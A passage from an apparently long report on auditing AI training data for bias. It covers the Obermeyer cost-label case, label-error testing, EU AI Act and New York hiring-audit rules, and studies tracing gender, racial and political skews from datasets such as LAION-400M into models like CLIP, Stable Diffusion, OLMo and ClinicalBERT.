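Black and White patients with the same score went on to have roughly the same costs, so the algorithm was well calibrated for cost. But it was badly calibrated for health. At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than White patients, and at any given score they had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

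The explanation is that, on average, $1,801 a year less was spent on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to other causes, including problems with transport, work and childcare, distrust of doctors, and discrimination by doctors. Their data could not separate these causes, but in any case an algorithm that predicts cost accurately will underestimate Black patients' needs.

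A simple audit of the labels would probably have missed this skew. Black patients had more active illnesses than White patients, 1.90 on average against 1.20, but they also had higher average costs, $8,442 against $7,540, so the cost label alone might seem to favour them. An audit can detect the skew only by comparing the costs of equally ill patients, which requires a measure of illness as well as the label.

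To estimate the effect on patients, the team simulated a fairer selection. They repeatedly replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They also trained three new algorithms in the same way on different labels, and looked at the patients each one placed in the top 3%:

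| Training label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Of the three algorithms, the one trained on total cost selected the patients with the highest costs, and the one trained on chronic conditions selected the patients with the most illness. A developer who chose among them by how well they predicted cost would have picked the one that selected the fewest Black patients.

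Doctors corrected little of the problem. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that chose patients at random among those with similar scores.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and got the same result. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Obermeyer and colleagues then worked with the company on a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They kept the same sample, inputs and training process, so the improvement came from the label.

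### Testing with labels that may be wrong

The most direct remedy is to relabel a sample of the test set with a method that doesn't share the original method's weakness. Li and colleagues' check of the redness labels did share it, because both groups of dermatologists had seen only photographs. Examining patients in person would be a stronger check, though much more expensive.

The sample should be random within each skin type, and the people relabelling it should not see the old labels or the model's answers. Relabelling only the images where the model's answer differs from the old label would save money, but it would miss any errors the model had copied from the annotators, because in those cases the answer and the old label match.

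Obermeyer and colleagues used another remedy, adding a second outcome measure based on the number of chronic conditions diagnosed. They also looked at blood pressure and laboratory results. These measures are imperfect too, because a patient who rarely sees a doctor may have an undiagnosed illness, and laboratory results exist only for patients who had the test. If Black patients' illnesses went undiagnosed more often, the true gap in health was even larger than the team reported. Several imperfect measures that agree are more convincing than one, provided they don't all fail for the same reason.

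A tester who can't afford either remedy can use a sensitivity analysis to work out how wrong the labels would have to be to change the conclusion. Suppose annotators again marked 15 of the 100 dark-skin images as red, but nobody knows how many cases they missed. A third model marks redness in 12 of those 15 images, or 80%, and in three of the other 85. It also detects 80% of the redness in light-skin images, where the labels are reliable, so it seems to do equally well on both.

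| Cases the annotators missed | Model's true detection rate on dark skin |
|---|---|
| 0 | 80% |
| 10 | 48–60% |
| 35 | 24–30% |

The results are ranges because the model's three apparent false alarms may or may not be real redness. If the hospital treats a gap of 15 points as serious, four missed cases could create one, and nine certainly would. The apparent equality therefore depends on the annotators having missed few cases. The analysis can't show how many they missed, but the hospital can use it to judge whether paying for better labels is likely to matter.

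### How developers report results

Researchers also call subgroup testing "disaggregated evaluation". In *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021) point out that designing such an evaluation involves many choices, some of which affect the results. A report that gives only a fairness score hides most of those choices. Publishing the counts behind the score, as in the table of older and younger patients, lets readers calculate whichever measure they need.

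Developers often pick a fairness measure somewhat arbitrarily and then adjust the model until it passes. Black, Naidu and colleagues (2023) argue that such adjustments often have little practical effect and can widen the gap they are supposed to close. They recommend that developers instead trace the unfairness to its source, such as the choice of label, and fix it there.

Working out where a model's harmful behaviour comes from is hard even for people with training. In a classroom exercise, 37 students who had all studied machine learning struggled to suggest sources. An audit finding at least gives developers a place to start looking.

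With language models, the main problem is that many tests ask short, artificial questions that differ from real use. A common test, BBQ, describes a scene with people from two social groups and asks a multiple-choice question about them. In half of the items, the description does not contain the answer, so the model should reply that it can't tell instead of relying on a stereotype. Developers report such scores in system cards, the documents they publish about a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's 2025 card for GPT-5 include BBQ results.

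Good scores on short questions may reveal little about bias in longer answers. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) adapted three standard measures of bias about gender and occupation to the realistic tasks of writing bedtime stories, inventing user personas and producing English exercises. In the paper's 2025 version, the standard measures had no significant correlation with the measures from the longer text. The model that scored as least biased on the short tests also did so on the longer text no more often than expected by chance. The study covers only one type of bias, so other short tests may do better, but developers should not assume that they do.

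Giskard, a company that tests AI systems, similarly criticizes BBQ and other benchmarks for showing how a model responds when asked directly about stereotypes, but not what it writes in an open-ended story. Giskard has released a dataset of such stories, StereoTales. The company has a commercial interest in more testing, but its criticism is consistent with the findings of Lum and colleagues.

Tests based on an audit of a language model's training data should resemble the way people use the model. Suppose the audit found that most engineers in the text were men, and people use the model to write children's stories. The tester could request several hundred children's stories about engineers and count the male and female engineers. A story has no correct answer, so error rates and calibration don't apply. The tester has to use something like a selection rate and decide what share of women would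 be reasonable.

### What the law requires

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act sets rules for the data used in high-risk systems, which include software for recruitment and credit scoring. Developers must examine their training, validation and test data for biases likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. They must also take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate the biases they find. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors.

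Article 10 also covers labelling and the assumptions developers make about what their data "are supposed to measure and represent". That medical cost represents medical need would be one such assumption.

None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the act in July 2026, set a start date of 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the act's Annex III, such as recruitment. For AI in products covered by EU safety law, including many medical devices, the start date is 2 August 2028. Most systems already on the market by their start date will be covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards.

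The amendment also makes some audits easier. Testing for racial bias usually requires knowing people's race, which European privacy law protects as sensitive data. The original act let developers of high-risk systems use such data, under strict conditions, to find and correct bias. A new Article 4a extends this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems and to the developers and users of other AI systems. They may use sensitive data only when strictly necessary and when other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective. They must delete the data when they have corrected the bias or when the retention period ends, whichever comes first. The permission already applies, so developers can begin audits before Article 10 takes effect.

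Meding argues that Article 10 regulates what goes into a model and does not prescribe any fairness measure for its outputs. Article 10 also does not define "bias". Article 9 requires developers to identify and manage foreseeable risks to fundamental rights, which could include discriminatory outputs, but it does not prescribe a fairness measure either.

The documentation rules refer most clearly to outputs. Annex IV requires developers to record the measures they used to test for "potentially discriminatory impacts", along with signed and dated test reports. They must also state the system's accuracy for the specific groups it is meant for and explain why their performance measures are appropriate. Under Article 13, the instructions for users must include performance for specific groups "when appropriate". Meding reads the documentation rules as requiring developers only to record tests that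 other articles already require.

New York City's Local Law 144 works the other way round. Employers in the city may not use an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias and they have published a summary. The audit examines the tool's results and does not have to cover its training data. The city's rules specify the measure, called the impact ratio:

Impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most-selected group

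In the table of older and younger patients, the ratio would be 17/38, or 0.45. The law sets no minimum ratio for a tool. Galdon Clavell and colleagues object that an employer who hires 50 of 100 men and one of two women would score a perfect 1, though hardly any women applied. The city's rules also let auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, so an auditor could exclude the women in this example, who are just under 2% of the 102 applicants.

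Selection rates are also the usual starting point in American discrimination law generally. In 2020, the lender Upstart agreed with the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, to let the law firm Relman Colfax examine its lending model. Black and colleagues recount that the firm found a legally relevant gap in selection rates between Black and White applicants. The next legal step was to look for a less discriminatory model that performed about as well. The investigators tried many combinations of input variables and found a candidate with somewhat lower performance, but Upstart had updated its model by the time they finished. Black and colleagues think tracing the gap to its source might have been faster.

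The US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (January 2025) recommends that manufacturers applying for approval of a medical device describe the data they used to develop and test it, and report its performance for relevant subgroups of patients. A reviewer could then check whether the device performs badly for the groups that are scarce in the data. Such guidance is not legally binding.

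The AI Act comes closest to requiring a link between the audit and the tests, because Article 10 requires measures against the biases that the examination identified. But a developer could respond by rebalancing the data and never test whether the model's behaviour had changed. Annex IV lists the description of the training data and the test results as separate items and does not expressly require the developer to show how one led to the other. A hospital buying a classifier could ask in its contract for a list of the skews the manufacturer found and the test it ran for each.

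## Comparing skews in the data with the model's behaviour

A test can show that a model treats groups differently without showing whether the difference matches one in its training data. To find out, researchers measure the same skew in both places. A single concept tells them little. If women appear in 25% of the training images of engineers and 25% of the generated ones, the match may be a coincidence. Researchers therefore repeat the comparison for dozens or thousands of concepts, plot the outputs against the data, and fit a straight line:

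skew in outputs = a + b × skew in data

Suppose women appear in 80% of the training images of nurses, 60% of teachers, 40% of lawyers and 20% of engineers, and that in the images the model generates, these figures are 95%, 65%, 35% and 5%. The slope b is 1.5, so a gap of 10 points between two occupations in the data becomes 15 points in the outputs. The correlation, which measures how closely the points follow a rising line, is 1, even though the model has exaggerated every skew. It would also be 1 for a model that copied the gaps exactly but showed ten points fewer women in every occupation.

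Real points scatter around the line. Those furthest from it are concepts where the model departs most from the usual pattern, and they are worth testing separately.

### Labelling the people in LAION-400M

The main obstacle with image datasets is that nobody has recorded who is in the pictures. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, labelled the whole collection automatically. Their copy contained about 376 million images because some of the original web links no longer worked. A detection program drew a box around each person. The team discarded boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because gender labels became unreliable at that size, and kept almost 200 million people in 108 million images.

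For gender, they used three models that handle both images and text to label a sample of 3 million boxes as female, male, mixed or unclear. They chose 100,000 boxes, nearly all of which all three models had labelled the same way, and trained a smaller classifier on most of them. The classifier then labelled the full dataset. It was right on 97.2% of the boxes held out for testing, but these were probably easier than average because the three models had labelled most of them the same way. On two other annotated datasets it scored 95% and 90%.

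The team labelled race and ethnicity in a similar way, using seven categories, and scored 87.4% on the held-out boxes. Two people then checked 648 images. They agreed with the classifier on race with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.638, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their agreement with each other was only slightly higher, at 0.654. The classifier therefore agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other, but perceived race is partly subjective, and more labelling would not change that. The gender classifier never confused men with women in this check, though it sometimes guessed the gender of a mostly hidden person from clothing. All the labels describe how people look and may not match how they identify.

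About 42% of the boxes show men and 35% show women. The classifier labelled 28% of people White, about four times as many as the next largest group, and labelled over half unclear. Among images whose captions contain crime-related words, the share of Middle Eastern people was about three times as high as in the dataset as a whole, and the share of Black people was one and a half times as high.

### From LAION-400M to CLIP and Stable Diffusion

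Girrbach's team then compared gender skews in the data with those in two kinds of model. They took 2,261 social categories, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", from one published list and 356 from another, keeping only words that appeared at least 100 times in the captions. For each category, they found the captions containing the word, selected the accompanying images that showed only women or only men, and calculated the share showing women.

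CLIP, the first kind of model, scores how well a piece of text fits an image. The team measured whether a category fitted images of women better than images of men:

d(c) = (mean fit with images of women − mean fit with images of men) / standard deviation of the fit

The researchers asked Stable Diffusion for pictures of each category until they had 100 showing exactly one person of identifiable gender, or had made 500 attempts. They then calculated the share of women, as they had for the training data.

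| Model | Images used to measure its skew | Correlation with the data | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | People from LAION-400M | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| CLIP | Two other image collections | 0.75 and 0.80 | 0.57 and 0.64 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4 | The model's own pictures | 0.80 | 0.63–0.64 |

These results use the longer list of categories. The correlations were weaker for the shorter list, which includes more adjectives and other words that often have nothing to do with people. The pattern held across 12 versions of CLIP.

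With more than 2,000 categories, chance cannot plausibly explain correlations this strong. Shared labelling errors could still inflate the Stable Diffusion result, because one of the three models that labelled examples for the dataset's gender classifier also labelled the generated pictures. If that model tends to label anyone wearing a nurse's uniform as a woman, its errors will skew both measurements in the same direction. Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4 were also trained on a larger LAION collection, so the audited dataset is only a stand-in for their training data.

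The comparison for race was inconclusive because too few captions combined the categories with people labelled as non-white. This problem is common, since a group that rarely appears in a dataset provides few examples for measuring its associations.

### What "60–70% of gender bias" means

Girrbach and colleagues summarise their result by saying that a straight line predicts 60–70% of the models' gender bias. The figure comes from R²:

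R² = 1 − (sum of squared distances from the line) / (sum of squared distances from the average)

R² is the share of the variation between categories that the line accounts for. An R² of 60–70% does not mean that the data caused that share of the harm, or that balancing the data would remove that much bias. A model could have an R² of 1 whether it doubled or halved every skew.

With an R² of 0.64, the line's predictions can also be well off for individual categories. Suppose the share of women in a model's pictures has a standard deviation of 25 percentage points across categories. The typical prediction error is then 25 × √(1 − 0.64), or 15 percentage points. That is accurate enough to choose which of 2,000 categories to test first, but not to replace the test.

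Some of the remaining 30–40% may come from labelling error, and some from indirect associations, as when a category often appears beside another word that often appears with women. It therefore isn't necessarily bias that the models added. Fitting curves instead of straight lines raised R² by only one to three points, so the straight-line fit is not the main problem.

A correlation also can't show that these particular images caused the skew. Stable Diffusion processes prompts with a text component from CLIP, and CLIP's training data, which OpenAI has not published, probably contains the same stereotypes. Comparing models trained on LAION datasets of different sizes gives better evidence about the cause.

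### Occupations and stereotypes in text

Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Bias Go?*, made the same kind of comparison for OLMo 7B, a language model with public training data. They looked up 220 occupations in the pretraining corpus, taking 100,000 documents for each, and counted words such as "he" and "she" in the same sentences. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female words than male ones. They then had the original model and two post-trained versions write over 3 million long-form responses about people in these jobs. For the original model, the share of texts about women correlated strongly with the share in the data, though the model wrote about women slightly less often.

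Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, compared individual sentences. Their tests use pairs such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent", and record which version the model finds more probable. For the data, they calculated how much more often two words appear within 40 words of each other than chance would predict:

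PMI(u, v) = log₂ [P(u, v) / (P(u) P(v))]

If "Italy" appeared near "lazy" twice as often as expected, the PMI would be 1. If it appeared near "diligent" half as often as expected, the PMI would be −1, and the corpus's skew towards the stereotype would be the difference, 2. Common words and short sentences can affect a model's preference regardless of their meaning, so the team adjusted for word frequency and sentence length.

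The adjusted correlation between corpus and model was absent before training, became clearly positive by step 2,000 in both models tracked, and stayed positive. This is better evidence than a single correlation in a finished model, because the same sentences produced no such pattern in an untrained model. It is less certain that the preferences represent stereotypes, because the sentence pairs come from two of the benchmarks that Blodgett and colleagues criticised, though one is in a revised version.

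The overall share of women in a model's output can also move away from the share in its data. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) asked successive versions of OLMo 3 for stories about workers in 15 occupations, without stating the workers' gender. By the last stage of post-training, the odds that the model made the worker a woman were 3.14 times those of the base model. That increase would turn a 50% share of women into 76%.

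Nothing in the fine-tuning data they examined explains a change of this size. Mentions of most of the 15 occupations leaned male, and female words outnumbered male ones by only 7.7% in the corpus as a whole. But the base model's occupational stereotypes persisted. Post-training mostly raised the line's intercept, which an auditor who looked only at the correlation would miss.

### Political content and eight policy issues

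In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025, revised 2026), Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues sampled documents from six datasets used to train three families of language model. They had two other language models label each document left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset.

The exact ratios are uncertain. On news articles with human labels, the classifiers found 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, so they may understate the imbalance. But about 39% of those test articles were neutral, compared with roughly 95% of the pretraining documents. If the classifiers mislabelled even a small share of the neutral pretraining documents as political, those errors could make up a large part of the apparent political content. As a check, the team counted documents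 from left- and right-leaning news outlets and found the same imbalance, although their list contained 74 left-leaning outlets and only 20 right-leaning ones.

They next compared the data with the models on eight policy issues, including welfare, migration and the environment. A dataset's stance on an issue is

stance = (supporting documents − opposing documents) / (supporting documents + opposing documents)

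In a sample of documents from RefinedWeb, the dataset behind the Falcon 2 model, 839 support stronger environmental protection and 217 oppose it, which gives the dataset a stance of +0.59. To measure the models' stances, the researchers took 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, worded each in 72 different ways, and collected 30 answers to each.

| Model | Data compared | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one | Correlation of stances | 95% interval |
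|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 base | Main pretraining data | 1.77 | 0.92 | 0.62 to 0.99 |
| OLMo 3 base | Later pretraining data | 1.66 | 0.91 | 0.59 to 0.98 |
| OLMo 3 after fine-tuning | Example conversations | 6.28 | 0.96 | 0.80 to 0.99 |
| OLMo 3 after preference training | Preference data | 4.46 | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| OLMo 3 final version | Same preference data | 4.46 | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
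| Falcon 2 | RefinedWeb | 2.27 | 0.88 | 0.46 to 0.98 |
| Pythia | The Pile | 2.55 | 0.66 | −0.09 to 0.93 |

The headline correlation of 0.88 is the average of these seven correlations, each calculated from only eight points, one per issue. With eight independent points, a correlation of 0.88 has a 95% interval of about 0.46 to 0.98, so the true relationship could be moderate or nearly perfect. Averaging the seven reduces this uncertainty less than averaging independent results would, because they all use the same eight issues and five come from one model family.

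The wording of the issues makes the evidence weaker still. Support counts as left-wing for four of them, such as expanding welfare, and as right-wing for the other four, such as restricting migration. RefinedWeb's stance is positive on all four left-wing policies and negative on all four right-wing ones. A hypothetical model that took the left-wing side of every issue equally strongly would therefore have a correlation of 0.91 with RefinedWeb, higher than Falcon 2's. The correlations show that data and models both lean left, but they are weak evidence that a model leans further left on the issues where its data do. Scoring every issue so that a positive number meant left-wing would test this more strictly.

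The datasets are also too similar to tell which one influenced a model. Their stances correlate at 0.96 on average, and those of RefinedWeb and the Pile correlate at 0.997. Falcon 2's correlation with the Pile, which its developers did not use, must therefore be between about 0.84 and 0.91. Comparing a model with a dataset it was not trained on is a useful control, and in this case it would show that the match is not specific to Falcon 2's own data.

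Results by training stage are available only for OLMo 3. Its post-training data contain less political text than its pretraining data but lean further left. The example conversations had significantly stronger stances than the combined pretraining datasets on five of the eight issues, and the preference data did on three. The correlation between data and model rose only from 0.91 at the end of pretraining to 0.96 after fine-tuning. Ceron and colleagues take this to mean that data and model already matched after pretraining. That is plausible, since the model's stances pointed the same way at every stage, but the intervals overlap too much for the correlations alone to establish it. The team also cautions that a correlation does not show that changing the data would change the model.

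### Measuring bias amplification

Correlation doesn't measure the size of a skew, so measuring amplification takes a different calculation. Zhao and colleagues introduced a widely used measure in 2017, and *Men Also Do Laundry* (2022) defines it formally. For each activity, the measure identifies the group that makes up more than its equal share of the training examples (over half, if there are two groups). It then calculates how much that group's share grows in the model's predictions and averages the changes across activities.

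This measure can miss a model's bias when the training data are balanced. If exactly half of the training images of cooking show women, neither group exceeds half, so cooking adds nothing to the total, even if the model labels 70% of cooks as women. In *DPA*, Tokas (2024) proposes measuring how well one can predict the group from the activity and the activity from the group. This also works for balanced data.

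Unequal group sizes cause a different problem. Suppose men make up 80% of the people in a dataset and 60% of the cooks. The 2017 measure treats cooking as a male activity, even though women's share of the cooks (40%) is twice their share of the dataset (20%). If the model's predictions raise men's share of cooks to 70%, the measure shows amplification even though the link between women and cooking has weakened. *Directional Bias Amplification* (2021), by Wang and Russakovsky, corrects for group size. It also separates two errors that the older measure combined, which are letting a person's gender influence the predicted activity and letting the activity influence the predicted gender. Wang and Russakovsky also recommend confidence intervals, because fairness results vary between training runs.

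Opposite changes can cancel out in a simple average. Thaler and colleagues subtract women's share in the data from women's share in the outputs and average the result over all occupations. If nurses were 80% female in the data and 90% in the outputs, while engineers went from 20% to 10%, the average change would be zero, although both stereotypes had grown. Their measure shows whether women appear more or less often in the outputs than in the data, but not whether the model strengthens stereotypes.

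*A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022) points out that zero amplification means only that the model is as biased as its data, so even a true zero may be a problem.

### How a mismatched comparison creates amplification

Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, asked why a model would exaggerate its data when training rewards it for fitting them. They compared Stable Diffusion's pictures of 62 occupations with training images whose captions named the same occupations. For each occupation,

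amplification = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

where G is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and T is the percentage in the training images.

A model can seem to amplify a skew in its training data when the test prompts differ from the training captions. Women appear in 25% of the training images of engineers but only 10% of the generated ones, an apparent amplification of 15 percentage points. However, the prompts were phrases like "A photo of the face of an engineer", which leave gender out, while many training captions mention it. Women appear in 40% of the engineer training images whose captions mention gender and 10% of those whose captions don't. The 10% matches the share in the generated images, so a like-for-like comparison shows no amplification.

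The gap arises because people tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. Captions state the gender for 68% of images of female mechanics but only 30% of images of male mechanics. Images whose captions omit gender therefore include a smaller share of women than the full set, and those captions most resemble the prompts.

Other differences matter too. Many captions containing "president" are about company or club presidents, whereas the model mostly drew heads of state. The team used a measure of text similarity to find the captions closest to each prompt, then repeated the comparison:

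| Training captions used for comparison | Average amplification (points) |
|---|---|
| Any caption naming the occupation | 12.57 |
| Captions that do not state gender | 8.66 |
| Captions most similar to the prompts | 6.76 |
| Captions meeting both conditions | 4.35 |
| Original captions, also used as the prompts | 0.68 |

The last figure is low partly because many of those captions specify a gender. Among the captions that do not, amplification was 2.05 points. With both conditions applied, some amplification also remained unexplained for particular prompts, at 1.11 points for "A photo of the face of" and 8.72 for "A portrait photo of". The averages exclude occupations that skewed toward one gender in the data and the other in the outputs, so they do not capture the largest departures from the data.

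A user who asks for an engineer still gets a woman only one time in ten, whichever captions the researcher uses for the comparison. The matched comparison can help a developer find the cause, because it suggests that the model largely learned what the images with gender-free captions showed. If so, adding images of women captioned "female engineer" might do little for users who type "engineer".

The same mismatch affects the LAION-400M study. Girrbach and colleagues counted all captions that contained a category, including those that stated gender, and compared them with pictures from prompts that did not state gender. Their correlations remain useful, but a larger gender skew in Stable Diffusion's pictures than in their data would not be good evidence of amplification.

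### Clinical text and word counts

Word counts are a rough guide to what a model has learned about patients. *Seeds of Stereotypes* (Hansen, Andersen et al., 2024) counted how often 18 diseases appeared near words for race in RedPajama, a large public text collection, and compared the results with the patients that GPT-4 invented for each disease. GPT-4 sometimes exaggerated the skew in the text, as with Black patients and high blood pressure, and sometimes reversed it. For example, Hispanic patients were underrepresented in text about tuberculosis but overrepresented among GPT-4's tuberculosis patients. OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4's training data, so the mismatch may simply mean that RedPajama is a poor substitute for it.

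Soetan (2026) could avoid that problem in *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions*. ClinicalBERT is a version of BERT further trained on the hospital notes in MIMIC-III. Soetan took 98 sentences from the notes, inserted descriptions such as "Black female", hid one word, and recorded the probability the model assigned to words like "agitated" or "refused" in the gap.

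Of the 32 statistically significant differences between the model's word probabilities for White men and those for other groups, 21 were in the opposite direction to the word counts in the notes. For example, "refused" appeared about twice as often per 10,000 words in Black patients' notes as in White patients', yet the model gave it a lower probability for Black women than for White men. Soetan concludes that the model generated most of the bias itself and that rebalancing the training data is unlikely to be enough.

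The count does not support such a strong conclusion. If the model's skews were unrelated to the word counts, about half would contradict them. Tossing a coin 32 times gives a split at least as uneven as 21 to 11 about 11% of the time. Among Black patients the split was 12 to 3, and 15 tosses would give a split at least that uneven only about 4% of the time. But these 15 results are not independent, because the word counts do not separate men from women. A single count for "requested" produced two of the contradictions.

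Many of the word counts also seem to be very small. Every rate for Asian patients is a multiple of 4.76 per 10,000 words, which is the rate a single occurrence would produce if their notes totalled only about 2,100 words. By the same reasoning, "agitated" appeared about six times in Black patients' notes. One fewer occurrence would have lowered its rate from 4.62 to 3.85, below the 4.38 for White patients, and turned two contradictions into matches.

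More importantly, the two figures measure different things. The corpus figure is how often a word appears anywhere in the notes of patients whom the hospital's records list as Black, whereas the model figure is how probable the word is in one sentence that explicitly calls the patient Black. ClinicalBERT learned from the notes, not the admission records, so it could link a word to race only where the text gave some sign of race. Soetan acknowledges that explicit descriptions of race may be rare in the notes and that the word counts ignore context.

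BERT was trained on general text before it was trained on hospital notes, so a skew that appears in the model but not in the notes could come from that earlier text. If the model's skew runs in the opposite direction to the skew in the data, the model has reversed the skew rather than amplified it.

For a fairer comparison, the auditor would find sentences in the notes that state a patient's race, count how often each word appears in the hidden word's position, and compare those frequencies with the model's probabilities. If such sentences were too rare, the auditor would have to leave the source of the bias undetermined.

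## Whether a bias in pretraining data survives later training

Many models are trained on several datasets in turn, and the audited dataset is often not the last. A hospital that wants a skin classifier, for example, would probably take a model already trained on millions of general photographs and fine-tune it, which means continuing its training on a smaller dataset for one task. An audit of the general photographs might find few people with dark skin, but it would not show whether that skew still affects the finished classifier.

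The bias transfer hypothesis is that biases a model learns in pretraining persist through adaptation and affect the adapted model's behaviour. If this is right, correcting a pretrained model once would help everyone who builds on it, but if not, each developer has to audit the data they add.

Comparing a model's bias before and after fine-tuning can't show whether bias from pretraining survived, because the pretraining and fine-tuning data may contain the same stereotype. If nurses are mostly women in both web text and the fine-tuning data, the final model may associate nurses with women even if fine-tuning erased everything it had learned earlier. Researchers therefore alter the bias in the pretrained model and check whether the final model changes, or use a regression that controls for bias in the fine-tuning data.

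### Biographies and toxic comments

Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, measured bias in the language model RoBERTa before and after fine-tuning. In one task, they fine-tuned it to predict people's occupations from more than 400,000 online biographies with the pronouns removed. Before fine-tuning, they compared the probabilities the model gave to "she" and "he" in sentences such as "she is a nurse". Afterwards, they divided the share of she/her biographies it classified correctly by the share for he/him biographies. In a second task, they fine-tuned the model to recognise toxic comments from Wikipedia discussion pages and measured its tendency to flag harmless comments that mention certain groups.

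They then added random noise to the pretrained model's word representations, applied an algorithm that removes gender associations from them, or replaced the model with one that had no pretraining. The final bias in the biographies task barely changed. Across the 28 occupations, the final biases with and without pretraining correlated at 0.93. After the debiasing algorithm, the model was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon from a he/him biography as from a she/her one. In the comments task, noise or a lack of pretraining modestly reduced the typical bias, but not the largest biases, such as the one against comments containing "gay".

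The regression had roughly this form:

log(final bias) = β₀ + β₁ × (bias before fine-tuning) + β₂ × (skew in fine-tuning data) + controls

The skew in the biography data was the share of each occupation's biographies that used she/her, and the skew in the comment data was the share of each group's mentions that were toxic.

| Task | Difference in the predictor | Associated change in the final measure |
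|---|---|---|
| Biographies | Pretrained model's pronoun gap smaller by 0.3, as much as debiasing achieved for nurses | 0.5% |
| Biographies | Share of she/her biographies up 10% | 6.5% |
| Comments | Pretrained model's negative sentiment about a group up 0.1 (one standard deviation) | 3.7% |
| Comments | Toxic share of the group's mentions up 10% | 6.3% |

The fine-tuning data were the stronger predictor in both tasks, but their lead was much smaller for comments and depends partly on which differences one compares.

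Changing a property of the data that strongly predicts a model's bias may not reduce that bias. When Steed and colleagues balanced the she/her and he/him biographies within each occupation, the final biases hardly changed (the correlation with the originals was 0.94). The pronoun share probably stands in for other differences in how the biographies describe men and women. Deleting every comment that mentioned the listed groups from the later training data didn't fix the pretrained model either. It still classified the single word "gay" as toxic, presumably because of how people use the word on the web. The same deletion worked on a model without pretraining, so the remaining bias came from pretraining.

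Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024) repeated most of these experiments on BERT in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*. The fine-tuning data again predicted the final bias better, and balancing the pronouns again failed. But they also removed from the biographies the 75 words whose representations in BERT were closest to "he" and "she", and this reduced the pretrained model's bias for every occupation. The title still goes too far, because in the comments task, deleting mentions of groups helped only a model without pretraining. (For that task, both papers print a formula for missed toxic comments where the text describes false alarms, apparently by mistake.)

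### Ten versions of CLIP

Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025) tested in *From Global to Local* whether bias in CLIP transfers to systems built on it. CLIP is the image-text model whose gender skews Girrbach and colleagues traced to LAION-400M, and developers often use it to process images in larger systems. Ramos and Hirota's team measured bias in 29 versions of CLIP and chose ten with similar accuracy but different levels of bias. They connected each version to the same language model, froze both, and trained only a small network that translates CLIP's output into a form the language model can use. All ten systems learned from the same data to caption images and answer questions about them.

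None of the 28 correlations between a version's bias before and after this training was statistically significant. They covered combinations of several bias measures with attributes such as gender and skin tone. The strongest correlation was 0.61 (p = 0.06).

This is weaker evidence against transfer than it sounds. With ten models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant, and if the true correlation were 0.5, the study would find a significant result only about three times in ten. The design also can't detect a bias that all the models share. If all ten associated nurses with women about equally strongly, and passed that association on to the finished systems, the correlation could still be zero.

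Ramos and colleagues suggest that the systems became alike because they all had to fit the same frozen language model. The average similarity between the ten versions' representations rose from 0.940 to 0.994 after training. That fits their explanation, but the systems' shared training data could also have made them alike, and similar representations can still produce different biases.

A version's measured bias also depended on the images used to test it. The version with the fourth-lowest gender bias overall had the highest bias of any version on pictures containing guitars. A pretrained model's bias on one collection of images may therefore be a poor guide to its bias on the images it handles later.

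### Cases where bias or its correction carried over

Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020) found in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* that reducing a model's bias in an intermediate fine-tuning stage could also reduce bias in models later fine-tuned from it. In one experiment, they fine-tuned RoBERTa to detect hate speech on the social network Gab, with a penalty for relying on the names of groups such as "Muslim". They then fine-tuned that model on posts from Stormfront, a white-supremacist forum, without the penalty.

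The final model correctly classified 81% of 25,000 harmless newspaper sentences that mention such groups. A model that had gone through both stages without the penalty got 77% right, and one trained only on Stormfront got 73%. The extra training and the penalty therefore each accounted for about half of the improvement.

Debiasing did not help in every case. On a task that involves working out whom a pronoun refers to, the debiased model had less gender bias than a model given the same extra training without debiasing, but more than a model without the extra training. Correcting two kinds of bias at once worked with one pair of datasets and mostly failed with another.

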